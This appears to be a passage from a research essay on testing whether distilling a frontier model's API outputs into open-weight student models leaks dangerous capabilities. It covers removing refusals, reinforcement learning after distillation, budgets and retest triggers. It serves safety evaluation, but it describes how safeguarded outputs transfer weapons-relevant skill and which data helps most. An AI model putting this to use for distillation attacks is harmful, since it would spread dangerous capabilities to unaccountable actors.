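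A forecast that assumes a steady trend can be badly wrong. Moonshot's published Kimi models rose from 33.3% in July to 81.0% in October on the company's exploit test, or about 15 points a month. At that rate, the example's base models would pass 46.7 in little more than a month. The baseline forecast should allow for at least one jump as large as any that open-weight models have recently made. If such a jump would exceed the limit, the developer should shorten the period its claim covers.

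### Testing a student before release

The best evidence on transfer would come from an experiment in which the developer plays the distiller:

1. Choose the strongest current open-weight models and remove their refusals, so that the test measures ability.
2. Collect answers through the ordinary API, in the form customers receive them and with every safeguard running.
3. Fine-tune students on different amounts of this data, up to $N$ exchanges.
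4. Continue training them with reinforcement learning.
5. Give the finished students the dangerous-capability tests, along with control students that had the same training without the teacher's outputs.

The choice of requests strongly affects the result. Kaunismaa and colleagues filtered their training data to remove chemicals that a model had classified as useful for weapons, and the student models still improved at weapons tasks. Data from general science or engineering helped much less than data from harmless chemistry close to the target. A developer that tested only a random sample of customer traffic could therefore miss the worst case. It should also collect permitted answers from fields closely related to the dangerous one.

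Comparing the student with the control students shows how much of the improvement came from the teacher. If a control scores 48 and the student scores 57, the teacher's outputs added 9 points. The top claim should still use the student's full score of 57, because a user of the student is just as dangerous whichever part of the training helped most.

#### Budget

The Frontier Model Forum writes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and how much computing power it has for training. A developer's test can use less of either than a real distiller would. Assuming, as earlier, 10,000 tokens per exchange and $9 per million tokens, a million exchanges would cost $90,000 at list price, though the developer would pay only what it costs to run the model. A hundred million would cost $9 million at list price, so most developers would have to train on fewer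 exchanges and extrapolate.

Suppose students trained on 10,000, 100,000 and a million exchanges recover 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the gap. If each tenfold increase keeps adding 0.1, ten million exchanges give 0.5 and a hundred million give 0.6. With the original scores of 30, 80 and 60, the student reaches the threshold when $g$ is 0.6. The developer's data sub-claim therefore has to establish that $N$ is well below a hundred million.

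If a defense cut a hundred million exchanges by 99%, the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for its own defenses, one million would remain. On the same invented trend, that would lower $g$ from 0.6 to 0.4 and the student's score from 60 to 50. The claim would then hold, but the student would still get two thirds of the original gain from a hundredth of the data. Real gains might level off sooner or rise suddenly, so the developer should do at least one expensive run to check the extrapolation.

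#### Choice of student

The developer should test several model families and use the highest final score, because the student that recovers the largest share of the gap is not always the most dangerous. A base model that scores 30 and has a $g$ of 0.5 ends at 55, while one that scores 50 and has a $g$ of 0.3 ends at 59. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, but a developer today would need to test much stronger ones.

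A rival may also have an unpublished base model. The developer can't train that model, but it can substitute one of its own earlier models that is slightly better than the best open-weight model. The substitute may learn unusually easily from the teacher because they belong to the same family. This would make the test too pessimistic, which is acceptable for a safety case as long as the developer reports it.

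#### Reinforcement learning afterwards

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* criticizes earlier tests, including one by Anthropic, for stopping right after distillation. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for almost every model, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. A test that stops after distillation can therefore give too low a score for the student a rival would release.

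It can also make a defense look better than it is. After reinforcement learning, students trained on data derived from the summaries and answers that commercial APIs return gained about as much as students trained on full reasoning traces. But O'Shei reports that exact traces kept their advantage through a light round of reinforcement learning in OpenAI's coding and security experiments.

OpenAI's round may have been too short to close the gap, or summaries may lose more of what matters in long coding tasks than in mathematics. The paper's students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, and all their tasks were mathematical, so we can't tell from either result how a large student would perform on a dangerous task. The developer should continue reinforcement learning until the student's score stops rising, or add a margin to the final score if the money runs out first.

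### Who has run parts of this test

Kaunismaa's team, which included researchers at Anthropic and Scale AI, published the most detailed version. It used eight tasks related to chemical weapons, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the main student and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher. Both models are now old, and the main experiments used only fine-tuning and 5,000 requests. The team also checked whether the weak model alone, or material from the internet, could have produced the same gain, as a leakage test should.

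Anthropic's private research on distilled models also covered dangerous capabilities. In its November post, OpenAI calls distillation a safety issue and explains why it protects exact reasoning traces for cyber safety. OpenAI's student experiment is the closest known example from a developer because it included some reinforcement learning. However, it compared two kinds of training data, while a leakage claim requires comparing the finished student with a danger threshold.

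These groups have shown that most of the steps are practical. A developer preparing a launch would have to do them together, on current models, and decide before seeing the results what score would stop the launch.

### Keeping the results safe

The test produces a model with dangerous skills and no refusals. The developer should protect its weights at least as well as the teacher's and delete them after the evaluation. Detailed results are sensitive too, because a list of which requests improved the student most would save a distiller a lot of work.

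Complete secrecy would also be a problem, because a developer that wants to launch has a reason to prefer a low estimate and could get one by choosing a weak student, collecting little data or skipping reinforcement learning. The developer could give the full results to a government institute such as CAISI or UK AISI, both of which already evaluate open-weight models and could train a student of their own. The public version could give the scores of the base model, student and teacher, the threshold, the number of exchanges, the amount of reinforcement learning and the range of error. That would give readers far more information than Anthropic's one sentence about dangerous capabilities, without revealing to distillers what to ask.

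*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* offers a precedent for sharing sensitive results of this kind. Its results were disclosed to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, and all three approved publication.

### When to repeat the test

Testing has to continue after launch, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, but for a leakage claim it has to give earlier warning because the developer cannot take back the outputs it has sold.

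The most important trigger for a new test is a better open-weight model. In the example, the claim fails when the base model's score reaches 46.7. If a new test takes a month and base models gain 4 points in that time, the developer has to start the test when the score reaches 42.7 to have results by the time the claim fails.

A developer needs to test a new teacher model before releasing it. Anthropic says MiniMax began querying a new Claude model within a day of its release, so a test that started on launch day would finish long after a distiller had collected the first transcripts.

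Other events should also prompt a review:

- The developer discovers a campaign, or a stock of transcripts on sale, that is larger than $N$.
- The API starts returning more, for example longer summaries of the reasoning, or someone finds a reliable way to extract the full traces.
- Researchers publish a training method that gets more from the same data.
- A real student model scores higher than the formula predicted.

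After any of these triggers, the developer can restrict access, return less reasoning or stop selling the model, but these steps only limit future collection. If distillers already have enough data, the developer can only warn the people who would have to defend against the new capability and help them prepare, which is a reason to set the triggers early.

### Is the claim too uncertain to be useful?

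A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the developer doesn't know $g$, can only guess at $N$ and can't see its rivals' base models, so multiplying the three estimates might produce a meaningless number that looks scientific.

Uncertainty about these numbers shortens the period for which the developer can make the claim. Suppose the test shows only that $g$ lies between 0.3 and 0.55. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the claim fails when the base model's score reaches 51.4 if $g$ is 0.3, or 35.6 if $g$ is 0.55. Open-weight models reach those scores after 5.4 and 1.4 months respectively. A cautious developer would therefore claim six weeks at most, while one with a precise estimate of 0.4 could claim four months. If $g$ might be 0.6 or more, the developer cannot make the claim for any period.

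In some launches the uncertainty hardly matters. If the teacher scores 62, a student that starts at 30 would have to recover 94% of the gap to reach 60. If the teacher scores 80 and open-weight models already score 57, recovering 13% of the gap is enough, and no realistic test would support the claim. Precise estimates matter mainly between these extremes, and a developer can find out which situation it is in with even a rough test.

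The forecasts can also improve. Each time a claim expires, the developer can compare the base models and students it predicted with those that appeared. After several rounds, a regulator would know how large the errors usually are and could require a margin of that size. Even while the errors remain large, a developer can learn from the calculation which assumptions its safety case depends on.

The sceptic is right that a developer cannot test every case. A rival with more chips may do far more reinforcement learning than the developer can reproduce, and a rival's private base model may be better than any stand-in. The developer should list these limits next to the result in its safety case and say how much stronger a rival would have to be for the claim to fail. With a $g$ of 0.4 and a teacher at 80, for example, the claim would fail if the rival's base model were about 17 points better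 than the one the developer tested. Regulators and outside experts can judge whether that is likely, even if they can't repeat the experiment.
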